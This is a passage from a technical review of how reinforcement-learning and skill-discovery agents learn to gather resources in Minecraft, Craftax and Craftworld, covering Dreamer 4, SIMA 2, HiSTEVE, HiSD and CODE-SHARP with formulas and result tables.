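To test the model, a human player tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as chopping a tree or building a wall. The player succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, the simulation keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or change. An agent trained in it could therefore have trouble learning how much wood is enough.

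Hafner and colleagues next gave the network an input that names one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stick. They trained it to predict the players' actions and whether the players had just earned the reward for each task. Reinforcement learning began after this training. Each practice run started from a moment in a recording, then repeated the same steps: the policy chose an action, the world model generated the next frame, and the network predicted the reward.

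The policy changes according to whether things went better or worse than the network had estimated. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s) - \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

Here $D^+$ contains the moments that turned out at least as well as expected, $D^-$ contains the rest, and $N$ is the total number of moments. Minimising the loss makes the actions in $D^+$ more likely and those in $D^-$ less likely. The loss doesn't depend on how far the outcome was from the expectation, so tasks with small rewards count as much as tasks with large ones. The prior is a frozen copy of the cloned policy. It receives the task, as ROCKET-3's reference policy receives the goal, so this penalty doesn't favour shared behaviour either.

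### The list that leads to a diamond

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long test episodes. The researchers guided it through 25 tasks rather than giving it diamonds as the only goal. An appendix lists the tasks with their quantities, starting with 10 logs, 20 planks and a crafting table and ending with mining diamonds. This is prompt chaining, with a much longer chain than the two steps STEVE-1 needed for planks.

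The list also specifies how much to gather, including ten logs. Its three crafting tables, three batches of sticks and one wooden pickaxe need 21 planks, which takes six logs. The researchers added the other four as a reserve, so an agent that collected all ten would be following instructions rather than hoarding.

In Dreamer 4's training, the reward for a diamond did very little to reinforce chopping down a tree. Each step of delay reduces the value of a future reward by 0.3%, and there are 20 steps per second, so a reward one minute away is worth less than 3% of its full value. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, and a reward that far away is worth less than $10^{-31}$ of its full value. The loss ignores the size of an advantage, so even a tiny one could count in principle, but errors in the network's estimates would almost certainly be much larger.

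The table gives success rates over 1,000 episodes, each starting with an empty inventory. VPT here means the early-game model, trained only by imitation. The other agents' only Minecraft data was the contractor recordings. Gemma 3 is a general image and text model that the researchers trained to play. Only Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds.

| Item | VPT | Cloned from scratch | Cloned from Gemma 3 | Cloned from world model, no task input | Cloned from world model, with task list | Dreamer 4 |
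|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |

The agent without a task input is the most informative one here because it made a wooden pickaxe in 77.3% of episodes and a stone one in 38.4% without being told to gather anything. This gathering is therefore a default behaviour, learned from recordings in which players did the same. Adding the task list made a large difference further along the tech tree. It also reduced the average time to the first log in successful episodes from 5.4 minutes to 1.2.

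Reinforcement learning, by contrast, had almost no effect on whether the agent got wood, because the cloned policy already did so in nearly every episode. It helped with iron pickaxes and diamonds, and it cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. Dreamer 4 is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can create a gathering habit. A more direct test would be to give the agent only the task of crafting an iron pickaxe, starting with an empty inventory. If it went to a tree, the experimenters would still have to compare it with the agent that has no task input, since that agent usually goes to a tree too.

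### Gathering in unfamiliar worlds

Cai and colleagues tested ROCKET-3 outside Minecraft without further training, using simple rules to translate its actions. In DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game levels, it collected fruit by shooting at it. In a realistic world built with Unreal Engine, it had to pick up injured people and carry them to stretchers. Reinforcement learning in Minecraft improved its scores in both. It sometimes failed because the new world required a skill it had not learned in Minecraft, such as opening a certain kind of door.

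ROCKET-3 also drove a small robot car towards a yellow ball behind a box. It reached the ball in 8 of 12 attempts, compared with 3 of 12 for ROCKET-2. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The car still hit obstacles and often failed over longer distances. Of these tests, collecting fruit is the closest to gathering, and there too people supplied the prompts specifying what to collect.

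Transfer between games is a central aim of SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind. The SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned one of the company's Gemini models on human play from ten games and simulated environments, then used reinforcement learning on tasks in the same environments. The training environments did not include Minecraft or ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village. Like a human player, the agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse.

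SIMA 2 gathered resources in these unfamiliar games. In Minecraft, it collected coal, cobblestone and logs, and it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories drawn from MineDojo. Its predecessor completed tasks in only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded on about 19% of a smaller set of tasks at their first attempt, but the comparison is rough because Gemini had probably been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft before it controlled a character. Knowledge from text alone was not enough, however. In the ten training environments, two Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks.

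ASKA is a better test of transfer because it came out only in 2024. SIMA 2 could do some tasks there from the start. It then improved through practice, with one Gemini model setting tasks and another scoring the results. On a fixed set of tasks that included gathering berries and picking up sticks, it passed less than a quarter at first and all of them by the end. After broader practice, it got far enough through ASKA's tech tree to build a shelter within an hour. This shows that gathering skills can improve in a new game without new human recordings, but researchers gave the agent instructions along the way, so it doesn't show that the agent would gather unprompted.

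In another demonstration, which comes closer to that, a more capable Gemini model gave SIMA 2 its instructions, and the user supplied a diagram showing how to build a campfire. The combined agent said it would first fetch wood and stone, and then it built the fire. No one told it step by step to collect the materials, but the diagram listed them.

### Only the final goal

The best 2026 results for agents given only a final goal also rely on a language model to choose the steps. *MineExplorer* (2026) tested agents built on general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found that performance dropped sharply when they had to infer hidden prerequisites. Even the best agent failed most tasks that required several such inferences. Four Gemini 4 Argon agents later defeated the Ender Dragon, which shows that this limit on language models isn't fixed, though those agents could call ready-made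 programs for walking and digging.

*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of planning with ordinary keyboard and mouse control. GPT-4o receives the final goal and, without a recipe list or expert route, chooses one sub-task at a time from a set that the lower-level policy can handle. The policy then carries out the sub-task using only what is on the screen. Tang and colleagues tested the system on 14 long tasks, giving agents only the final goal.

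On the tasks that involved collecting resources and crafting, HiSTEVE succeeded 42.9% of the time, OpenHA 14.3%, JARVIS-VLA 7.1%, and STEVE-1 0%. JARVIS-VLA's network can often state a recipe when asked, but knowing which materials an item requires evidently doesn't ensure that an agent will collect them and finish the item.

Tang and colleagues also measured what each part of their system contributed. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's success on short tasks, such as chopping trees, from 65.1% to 80.7%, but success on the 14 long tasks stayed at 14.3%. With so few long tasks, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. With the policy held fixed, replacing a simple time limit for each sub-task with the full planning and checking system raised long-task success from 10.7% to 25.0%.

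HiSTEVE also uses a separate network to estimate when a sub-task is complete. The planning system then checks the screen and decides whether to move on. The policy that chops the tree therefore doesn't decide when to start gathering wood or when it has enough.

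## Skill discovery in Craftax, Craftworld and Minecraft

HiSTEVE's planner picks each sub-task from a set its designers prepared. Skill-discovery methods try to find such a set automatically, so they could show whether gathering emerges as a separate skill when nobody has named it. Three papers posted in 2026 try this. HiSD looks for recurring segments in recordings of play, a second method extracts skills from solved tasks by predicting what short sequences of actions will achieve, and CODE-SHARP has a language model write the skills as programs. None produced a single general gathering skill, and most of the knowledge of what to gather came from outside the trained agents.

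### The Craftax environment

Craftax is a top-down grid game that runs much faster than Minecraft. The smaller version, Craftax-Classic, is based on Crafter. The agent can see only part of its 64 by 64 map. The game has 22 achievements, ranging from collecting wood to mining a diamond, which can require up to nine earlier steps. The agent also has to eat, drink, sleep and fight. Craftax-Extended adds eight more levels, including dark mines.

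The recipes have no planks or sticks. A workbench and a wooden pickaxe together take three wood, and a stone pickaxe takes one more wood and one stone. An agent that starts with nothing therefore needs four wood and one stone to make one.

### HiSD: from recordings to segments

In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe HiSD (Hierarchical Skill Discovery), which finds skills from the images in a recording, without the player's actions, rewards or labels. The only thing the researchers specify about the skills is their maximum number, $K$.

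HiSD starts by converting each frame into a list of numbers and assigning it to one of the $K$ skills. Each skill has a prototype, which is a typical frame description. The method chooses the assignment $\Gamma$ that minimises

$$\langle C,\Gamma\rangle + \alpha R(\Gamma) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\Gamma^\top \mathbf{1}\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here $\Gamma_{tk}$ is how strongly frame $t$ belongs to skill $k$, and $C_{tk}$ is how much that frame differs from the skill's prototype. The term $R$ penalises assigning different skills to nearby frames. The last term penalises overall skill use that is too far from a target $q$, which is usually uniform across skills.

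Suppose five consecutive frames, judged by appearance alone, match wood, wood, stone, wood and wood. Relabelling the middle frame as wood makes its visual match slightly worse but gives it the same label as its neighbours. The method would usually make that change and treat all five frames as one stretch of collecting wood. It doesn't require every skill to appear in every recording, or the skills to appear in a fixed order.

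### From segments to larger units

HiSD then replaces each unbroken stretch of one skill with a single symbol, joins the recordings together and compresses the result with the Sequitur algorithm. When a pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, Sequitur replaces both copies with a new symbol. If a new symbol ends up in use only once, Sequitur removes it and restores its contents. HiSD adds a marker between recordings and doesn't allow any new symbol to span it.

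In this example of three short recordings, w stands for collecting wood, b for making a workbench, p for making a wooden pickaxe and s for collecting stone. A slash separates the recordings.

w b p / w b p s / w b

The table shows the compressed sequence as Sequitur reads along.

| Symbols read so far | Compressed sequence | Units |
|---|---|---|
| w b p / w b | A p / A | A = w b |
| w b p / w b p | B / B | B = w b p |
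| w b p / w b p s | B / B s | B = w b p |
| w b p / w b p s / w b | B / B s / A | A = w b, B = A p |

In the second row, the pair "A p" has occurred twice, so Sequitur replaces it with B. A is then used only once, inside B, so Sequitur removes A. Sequitur restores A after the last recording, because the sequence of collecting wood and making a workbench now occurs both inside B and on its own. The final grammar has one unit that ends with making a workbench and a larger one that continues to making a pickaxe. The second recording becomes a tree with B and s at the top level, A and p inside B, and w and b inside A.

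A small error can undo this. If HiSD mistakenly finds an extra segment x in the last recording, making it w x b, the pair "w b" no longer occurs outside B. A then disappears, and the last recording shares only single skills with the other two.

The symbols also omit quantities. Collecting one log and collecting five in a row both become a single w, so the grammar can't represent how much wood a workbench needs.

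### Segments and trees

Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD and two earlier methods, OMPN and CompILE, on six sets of 500 recordings. Both earlier methods require the player's actions and also received the correct order of the sub-tasks. A program produced reference labels from inventory changes and the game's record of events.

The main measure is overlap. For each skill, this is the number of frames that both the method and the reference label as that skill, divided by the number that at least one of them labels as that skill. If HiSD labels frames 1 to 10 as wood and the reference labels frames 6 to 15, the overlap is 5 out of 15, or 33%. The table also gives the number of different trees that describe the 500 recordings, except for CompILE, which doesn't produce trees. The reference trees come from running the same grammar algorithm on the reference labels.

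| Recordings | HiSD overlap | OMPN overlap | CompILE overlap | Reference trees | HiSD trees | OMPN trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, wood and stone twice each | 63% | 75% | 76% | 9 | 9 | 499 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 30% | 45% | 1 | 36 | 500 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varying order | 59% | 27% | 32% | 7 | 47 | 500 |
| Craftax, six goals | 62% | 49% | 56% | 5 | 13 | 391 |
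| Minecraft, 44 skill labels | 31% | 14% | 6% | 293 | 500 | 500 |
| Minecraft, 14 skill labels | 38% | 14% | 6% | 151 | 500 | 500 |

The six-goal set is closest to the question of sharing, because its recordings have different target items that require some of the same steps. HiSD described them with 13 trees, not far from the reference's 5, while OMPN used 391. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OMPN because the lowest level of its trees consists of individual game actions, so two recordings with different routes to the same tree trunk may well produce different OMPN trees.

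In Minecraft, HiSD produced a different tree for every recording. Some of this variety was real, since even the reference labels gave 151 or 293 trees for the task of collecting two blocks of stone. Segmentation errors added much more. With 44 labels, HiSD's average tree had 283 nodes, compared with 23 in the reference. Sequitur treats two almost identical sequences as different, so each stray segment can break up a unit that would otherwise recur. Harvey and colleagues suggest replacing Sequitur with a probabilistic grammar, which could treat a slightly different sequence as a noisy copy of an existing one.

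However, counting whole trees understates reuse, because two trees that differ anywhere count as different, even if both contain the same unit for collecting wood and making planks.

### Where the gathering in the recordings came from

HiSD learned from recordings of agents that could already gather, so any gathering skill it found was already present in their behaviour. In Craftax, a planning program with handwritten guidance produced the recordings. The researchers also simplified the game by showing the whole map and removing monsters, hunger and nightfall. In Minecraft, the recordings came from VPT, which often wandered or repeated itself.

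Without help, HiSD assigned collecting wood from different directions to one skill and kept it separate from using a workbench, even when the workbench stood next to the trees. This grouping can be reused to recognise wood-gathering, but it is specific to wood because HiSD groups frames that look alike, and a tree doesn't look much like a block of stone.

The grammar can't group the materials into one gathering skill either, because every unit Sequitur creates stands for one fixed sequence, such as wood and then a workbench. A general skill would need a unit that could stand for wood in one task and stone in another, but this kind of grammar can't express alternatives.

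The researchers also used their knowledge of the game to set $K$, basing it on the number of distinct events in each task, such as collecting a resource or crafting an item. In a single run on the fixed-order stone pickaxe recordings, overlap was 78% with the correct value of five. It fell to 40% with four and 47% with six, but was 76% with seven. In Minecraft, the 44 labels make distinctions such as that between oak and birch logs. For the version with 14 labels, the researchers merged the kinds of log by hand and gave HiSD the smaller limit.

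### Training agents with HiSD's skills

Harvey and colleagues used the recorded actions to turn the segments into options. They trained a policy for each skill by behavioural cloning, and trained classifiers to estimate when the skill could start and, in Craftax, when it should stop. A larger unit from the grammar runs its parts in order. They then used PPO to train a high-level policy to choose among skills, units and basic actions.

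In Craftax, the task was to make a wooden pickaxe, with a reward only for the finished item. The agent with HiSD's units came close to the maximum reward of 1 within about 30,000 steps. An agent with CompILE's skills reached roughly 0.7, and PPO with only the basic actions failed completely.

The larger units mostly made learning faster. After 100,000 steps, an agent with only HiSD's individual skills earned 0.97, the same as the agent with the units. When fewer recordings had action labels, the units could hurt performance, because a mistake in one cloned policy spoiled the steps that followed it. With 200 labelled recordings, the agent with only individual skills earned 0.84, while the agent with the units earned 0.11. These results vary a lot, since most training runs either solved the task or earned nothing.

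The agent collected wood without a separate reward for it. But the stone-pickaxe recordings included making a wooden pickaxe as an intermediate step, so they already showed the whole sequence from collecting wood to making the wooden pickaxe. A single unit could in principle carry out most of the task.

In Minecraft, the task was to collect a log. The agent with HiSD's units succeeded about 50% of the time, more often than the agent with individual skills. Agents with skills taken from the reference labels succeeded every time, and PPO with basic actions failed. The classifiers for deciding when to stop a skill were too unreliable to use in Minecraft, so skills ran mainly to a time limit. Since VPT could already chop trees, the 50% largely measures how much of an existing skill remained after it was split up and copied. The task doesn't test unprompted gathering, because the log was the goal.

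### Skills defined by what happens next

HiSD groups moments that look similar, while *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* groups moments where the same actions lead to the same results. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo posted the latter paper in 2026, but it is based on research from 2018 to 2021.

The researchers used a small version of the Craftworld game from the policy-sketches study. The agent has to make a hammer from a handle, which requires wood, and a head, which requires stone. They describe the result of each step by an outcome, which lists the changes in five item counts:

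$$\sigma = (\Delta\text{wood},\ \Delta\text{stone},\ \Delta\text{handle},\ \Delta\text{head},\ \Delta\text{hammer})$$

Picking up wood gives $(1,0,0,0,0)$. Turning wood into a handle gives $(-1,0,1,0,0)$. The description of a state $s$ contains the outcomes that the agent can expect from every possible sequence of $k$ actions:

$$\phi_k(s) = \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_k\big] : (a_1,\dots,a_k)\in \mathcal{A}^k\Big\}$$

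where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. If an agent is two squares to the left of some wood, with nothing in between, then going right twice gives no change followed by one wood. The same is true of any other map in which wood lies two squares to the right. If nothing else is within reach in either case, the two positions have the same description for $k=2$, wherever they are on their maps. A skill defined over these descriptions therefore works on maps that the agent has never seen.

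A larger $k$ gives the skill more information but makes matches rarer. To illustrate this, Vereecken and colleagues generated all 660 tasks of a certain kind on grids of six squares, with 2,544 states in total. Only 370 of these states differed in the outcomes they led to within six actions, and only 217 within three.

They also prove that a policy can transfer without loss between states whose predictions match for action sequences of every length. The proof assumes that a plan fixed at the start does as well as reacting along the way, and that the outcomes have equal value in the tasks. The Craftworld experiments used predictions for sequences of at most four actions, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

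### Making a hammer on 100 maps

The researchers generated 100 maps, each 4 by 4 squares, and solved each one separately. For each test map, they searched for a few options that made the solutions to the other 99 maps as probable as possible. An agent then learned the test map from scratch and could use these options as well as its basic actions. It lost 1 point for each action and gained 1,000 for finishing the hammer.

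Agents with these options learned faster than agents without them at every value of $k$ from 1 to 4, and $k = 3$ worked best. Looking four steps ahead made the descriptions more detailed, and 99 solutions were probably too few to learn from them. Even a single option helped, and adding more improved learning up to a point.

In a second game, the agent had to get through a series of rooms, some of which contained a key for a locked door. Options learned in two-room tasks helped in tasks with three to five rooms almost as much as options learned in tasks with that same number of rooms. They made little difference in two-room tasks, where the drawback of having more choices roughly cancelled out the benefit of the options.

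The Craftworld result is good evidence of reuse across maps but not across goals, because every task was to make a hammer. An agent that had learned the best way to start making a hammer would benefit even if it had no separate skill for collecting wood.

Vereecken and colleagues found that agents with a set of four options did not use one for wood and another for stone. They compared 100 runs in which the agent collected stone, made the head, collected wood, made the handle and finished the hammer. One option was common at the start, two seemed to handle alternative routes of the same length, and the fourth was used mostly towards the end. Repeating the discovery process from a different random start produced quite different options. Many ways of dividing up a solution explain it equally well, and nothing in this experiment favoured a division by material.

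One option could in theory gather both wood and stone. Its policy is a simple network that assigns weights to the predicted outcomes, so it could give positive weight to gaining either material and head for whichever was nearby. The researchers could test for this by placing the agent beside each material in turn and checking whether the same option picked up both.

Besides the item list, the designers gave the agent perfect predictions of its outcomes, which it would normally have to learn. They also derived the options from complete solutions, so each demonstration already included gathering the materials for the hammer. The options would not account for a material missing from the list, such as wool, much as MiniCrafter's successor features would not account for an event that the designers left out.

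### CODE-SHARP: skills as reward programs

HiSD and the outcome-based method both need behaviour to learn from. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) instead starts with an untrained agent and uses a language model to choose what the agent should practise. The model reads the game's source code and writes each skill as a short Python program. The program contains a success condition, such as having a stone pickaxe, and a list of immediate requirements, each paired with the name of an existing skill that can meet it.

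The paper's example is a program for making a stone pickaxe. The program points to the skill for mining wood if the agent has no wood, to mining stone if it has no stone, and to making a crafting table if none is nearby. Mining stone has its own program, which in turn requires a wooden pickaxe, so the language model never has to write out the whole chain.

At every step of play, ordinary code finds the skill that the agent should carry out now. For a target skill $\sigma$ in state $s$, the rule is

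$$T(\sigma,s) = \begin{cases} T(u_i,s) & \text{if } c_i \text{ is the first unmet requirement of } \sigma\\ \sigma & \text{if all requirements are met}\end{cases}$$

where $u_i$ is the skill listed next to requirement $c_i$. The code keeps following unmet requirements until it reaches a skill the agent can attempt immediately.

In this example, the agent starts with nothing and its target is a stone pickaxe. We assume that the programs contain the correct Craftax recipes and that, when making the wooden pickaxe, they check for a table before wood. We also assume that trees are close enough for the table to stay nearby.

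| Wood held | Tools and stone | Current skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Mine wood |
| 1 | none | Mine wood, because the table needs two |
| 2 | none | Make a table |
| 0 | table | Mine wood |
| 1 | table | Make a wooden pickaxe |
| 0 | table, wooden pickaxe | Mine wood |
| 1 | table, wooden pickaxe | Mine stone |
| 1 | table, wooden pickaxe, one stone | Make a stone pickaxe |

The agent collects exactly four wood, the amount the recipes require. It goes back to the trees each time it uses wood, because no program adds up the total in advance. Plan4MC's planner would have sent it for all four at the start. An agent that began with some wood would skip the corresponding steps, so the system as a whole adjusts to how much wood is needed, but it does so through a check in the code.

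### One agent and a growing set of skills

A single goal-conditioned network learns all the skills by PPO. Its input includes an encoding of the current skill's name, but not the target. The network receives the same skill name, "mine wood", whether the wood is for a table, a pickaxe or a sword. The gathering skill is therefore shared by design, as with policy sketches, although here the skills also share one network.

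The network receives a reward whenever it completes the current skill. The reward grows as the skill's success rate falls, up to a limit, so a mastered skill brings much less reward than one the agent rarely completes.

In each round, the language model proposes ten new skills and writes programs for them. In another call, the model chooses up to two of these skills. A copy of the agent then practises with the new programs, and a skill joins the set if the copy's success rate on it improves by more than 5 percentage points. In later rounds, the language model also revises existing programs, and Bornemann and colleagues keep a revision if the agent does better with it. They can test a revision without retraining the network because it only changes which skill the code selects.

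When the agent is carrying a rare item, such as iron, it is also more likely to receive a practice target that uses that item. In tests on the larger version of Craftax, removing this feature cut the average score from 50.6 to 31.9.

### Results on 22 achievements

Bornemann and colleagues compared CODE-SHARP with two earlier methods in which a language model also proposes goals. ELLM prompts the model with a written description of the agent's situation to get suggestions for what to do next, then rewards the agent if a description of what happened resembles one of them. OMNI gives the model lists of tasks the agent can and can't do and prompts it for new ones that are interesting and learnable. Each OMNI task is a fixed sequence of conditions, and the agent gets a reward only after meeting all of them in order.

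Each agent trained for 100 million steps on Craftax-Classic. CODE-SHARP and OMNI received the source code with all mentions of the achievements removed. The table also includes a version of CODE-SHARP in which the language model had to write out the full list of prerequisites for every skill. This version used the same trained network.

| Achievement | CODE-SHARP | Full lists | OMNI | ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
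| Collect wood | 89.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 99.9% | 99.4% | 77.9% | 72.7% |
| Collect stone | 99.8% | 20.0% | 69.9% | 9.7% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 99.7% | 53.2% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
| Collect iron | 98.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Defeat a zombie | 13.5% | 1.2% | 86.3% | 97.3% |
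| Median of all 22 | 94.8% | 38.9% | 15.8% | 8.1% |
| Mean of all 22 | 67.2% | 44.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% |

All four agents could collect wood, but only the two that used CODE-SHARP's network ever collected iron. CODE-SHARP's advantage was much smaller for achievements outside the tech tree. It never achieved waking up after sleep, and it did far worse than OMNI and ELLM against zombies. The gap looks larger in the median than in the mean because more than half of the achievements involve gathering materials or crafting.

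The zombie result may come from a mistake in some of the language model's programs. They counted a monster as defeated when it disappeared, but monsters also disappear when they move out of range.

Each row comes from a separate test, in which Bornemann and colleagues gave each agent the discovered skill whose name was closest to the achievement. This is how CODE-SHARP could make a wooden pickaxe more often than it collected wood, and how the version with full lists could make a stone pickaxe more than twice as often as it collected stone. The list for stone evidently worked less well than the list for a stone pickaxe, although making the pickaxe also involves collecting stone.

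The same network made an iron pickaxe in 94.7% of tests with one set of programs and 16.5% with another. The less successful programs were full lists, which couldn't adapt at each step and contained more errors. The network could chop and mine equally well with both sets, so this comparison is the clearest evidence that the programs determine whether it uses those skills at the right time.

### How much the language model knew already

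Bornemann and colleagues withheld the game's source code to test how much CODE-SHARP depends on it. They told the language model only what the game contained and how it represented the agent's situation. In this test, which used a different language model from the main experiment, the mean fell from 73.3% to 62.3%, while the median hardly changed. However, the system never produced a working skill for iron tools or diamonds, because the language model used Minecraft's recipes, which differ from the game's.

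The language model's knowledge of Minecraft was evidently accurate enough for wood and stone. Further along the tech tree, the agent made the wrong preparations because it had the wrong recipe, and it couldn't discover the error through practice. Unlike the agent in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction*, this agent doesn't learn which materials an item requires. Revising a program can correct some mistakes, but only if the language model thinks of the correction.

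The programs can handle recipes that change. In XLand-MiniGrid, another grid game, the rules for combining objects vary from episode to episode, and there are 18 possible rules for obtaining a red key. CODE-SHARP's agent got the key in 37.5% of episodes, compared with 7.5% for ELLM. A program can select which objects to look for based on the current situation, and the network then controls the agent as it collects them.

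### Preparing for a dark mine

In a longer experiment on Craftax-Extended, CODE-SHARP discovered about 90 skills and trained its agent for 2 billion steps. A language model then wrote programs that combined these skills to complete four long tasks. The agent scored 50.5 on average, and an agent that had trained on the game's own rewards and then practised each task scored about the same (47.9). A rule that kept the agent's health above a minimum made the game easier for both agents.

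One of these tasks tests whether the system can gather materials long before it needs them. The agent has to pass through a dark mine, where it needs torches, but it can collect the materials for them only on earlier levels. An example program for this task sends the agent for water, food and a stone sword before it leaves the first level. The program doesn't mention torches, though one of the skills it calls might require them.

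The agent reached the mine in 59.8% of attempts but the next level in only 0.9%. The agent trained on the game's rewards reached the mine in 38.9% of attempts and the next level in 5.6%. The mine also contains monsters that the agent has to kill before it can leave, so a lack of torches may not be the main cause. Counting the torches each agent carried into the mine would help settle this.

In another task, which explicitly included making torches, CODE-SHARP's agent made them 97.6% of the time, so it could collect the materials when a program required it to.

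CODE-SHARP's network probably couldn't make such preparations by itself. During training, the code selects "make a stone pickaxe" only when the agent already has the wood and stone and is near a table, so the network never practises that skill with the materials missing. A similar gap in STEVE-1's training left it unable to get from planks back to trees. This could be tested directly by switching off the code that selects the current skill, then giving the network an empty inventory and the instruction to make a stone pickaxe.
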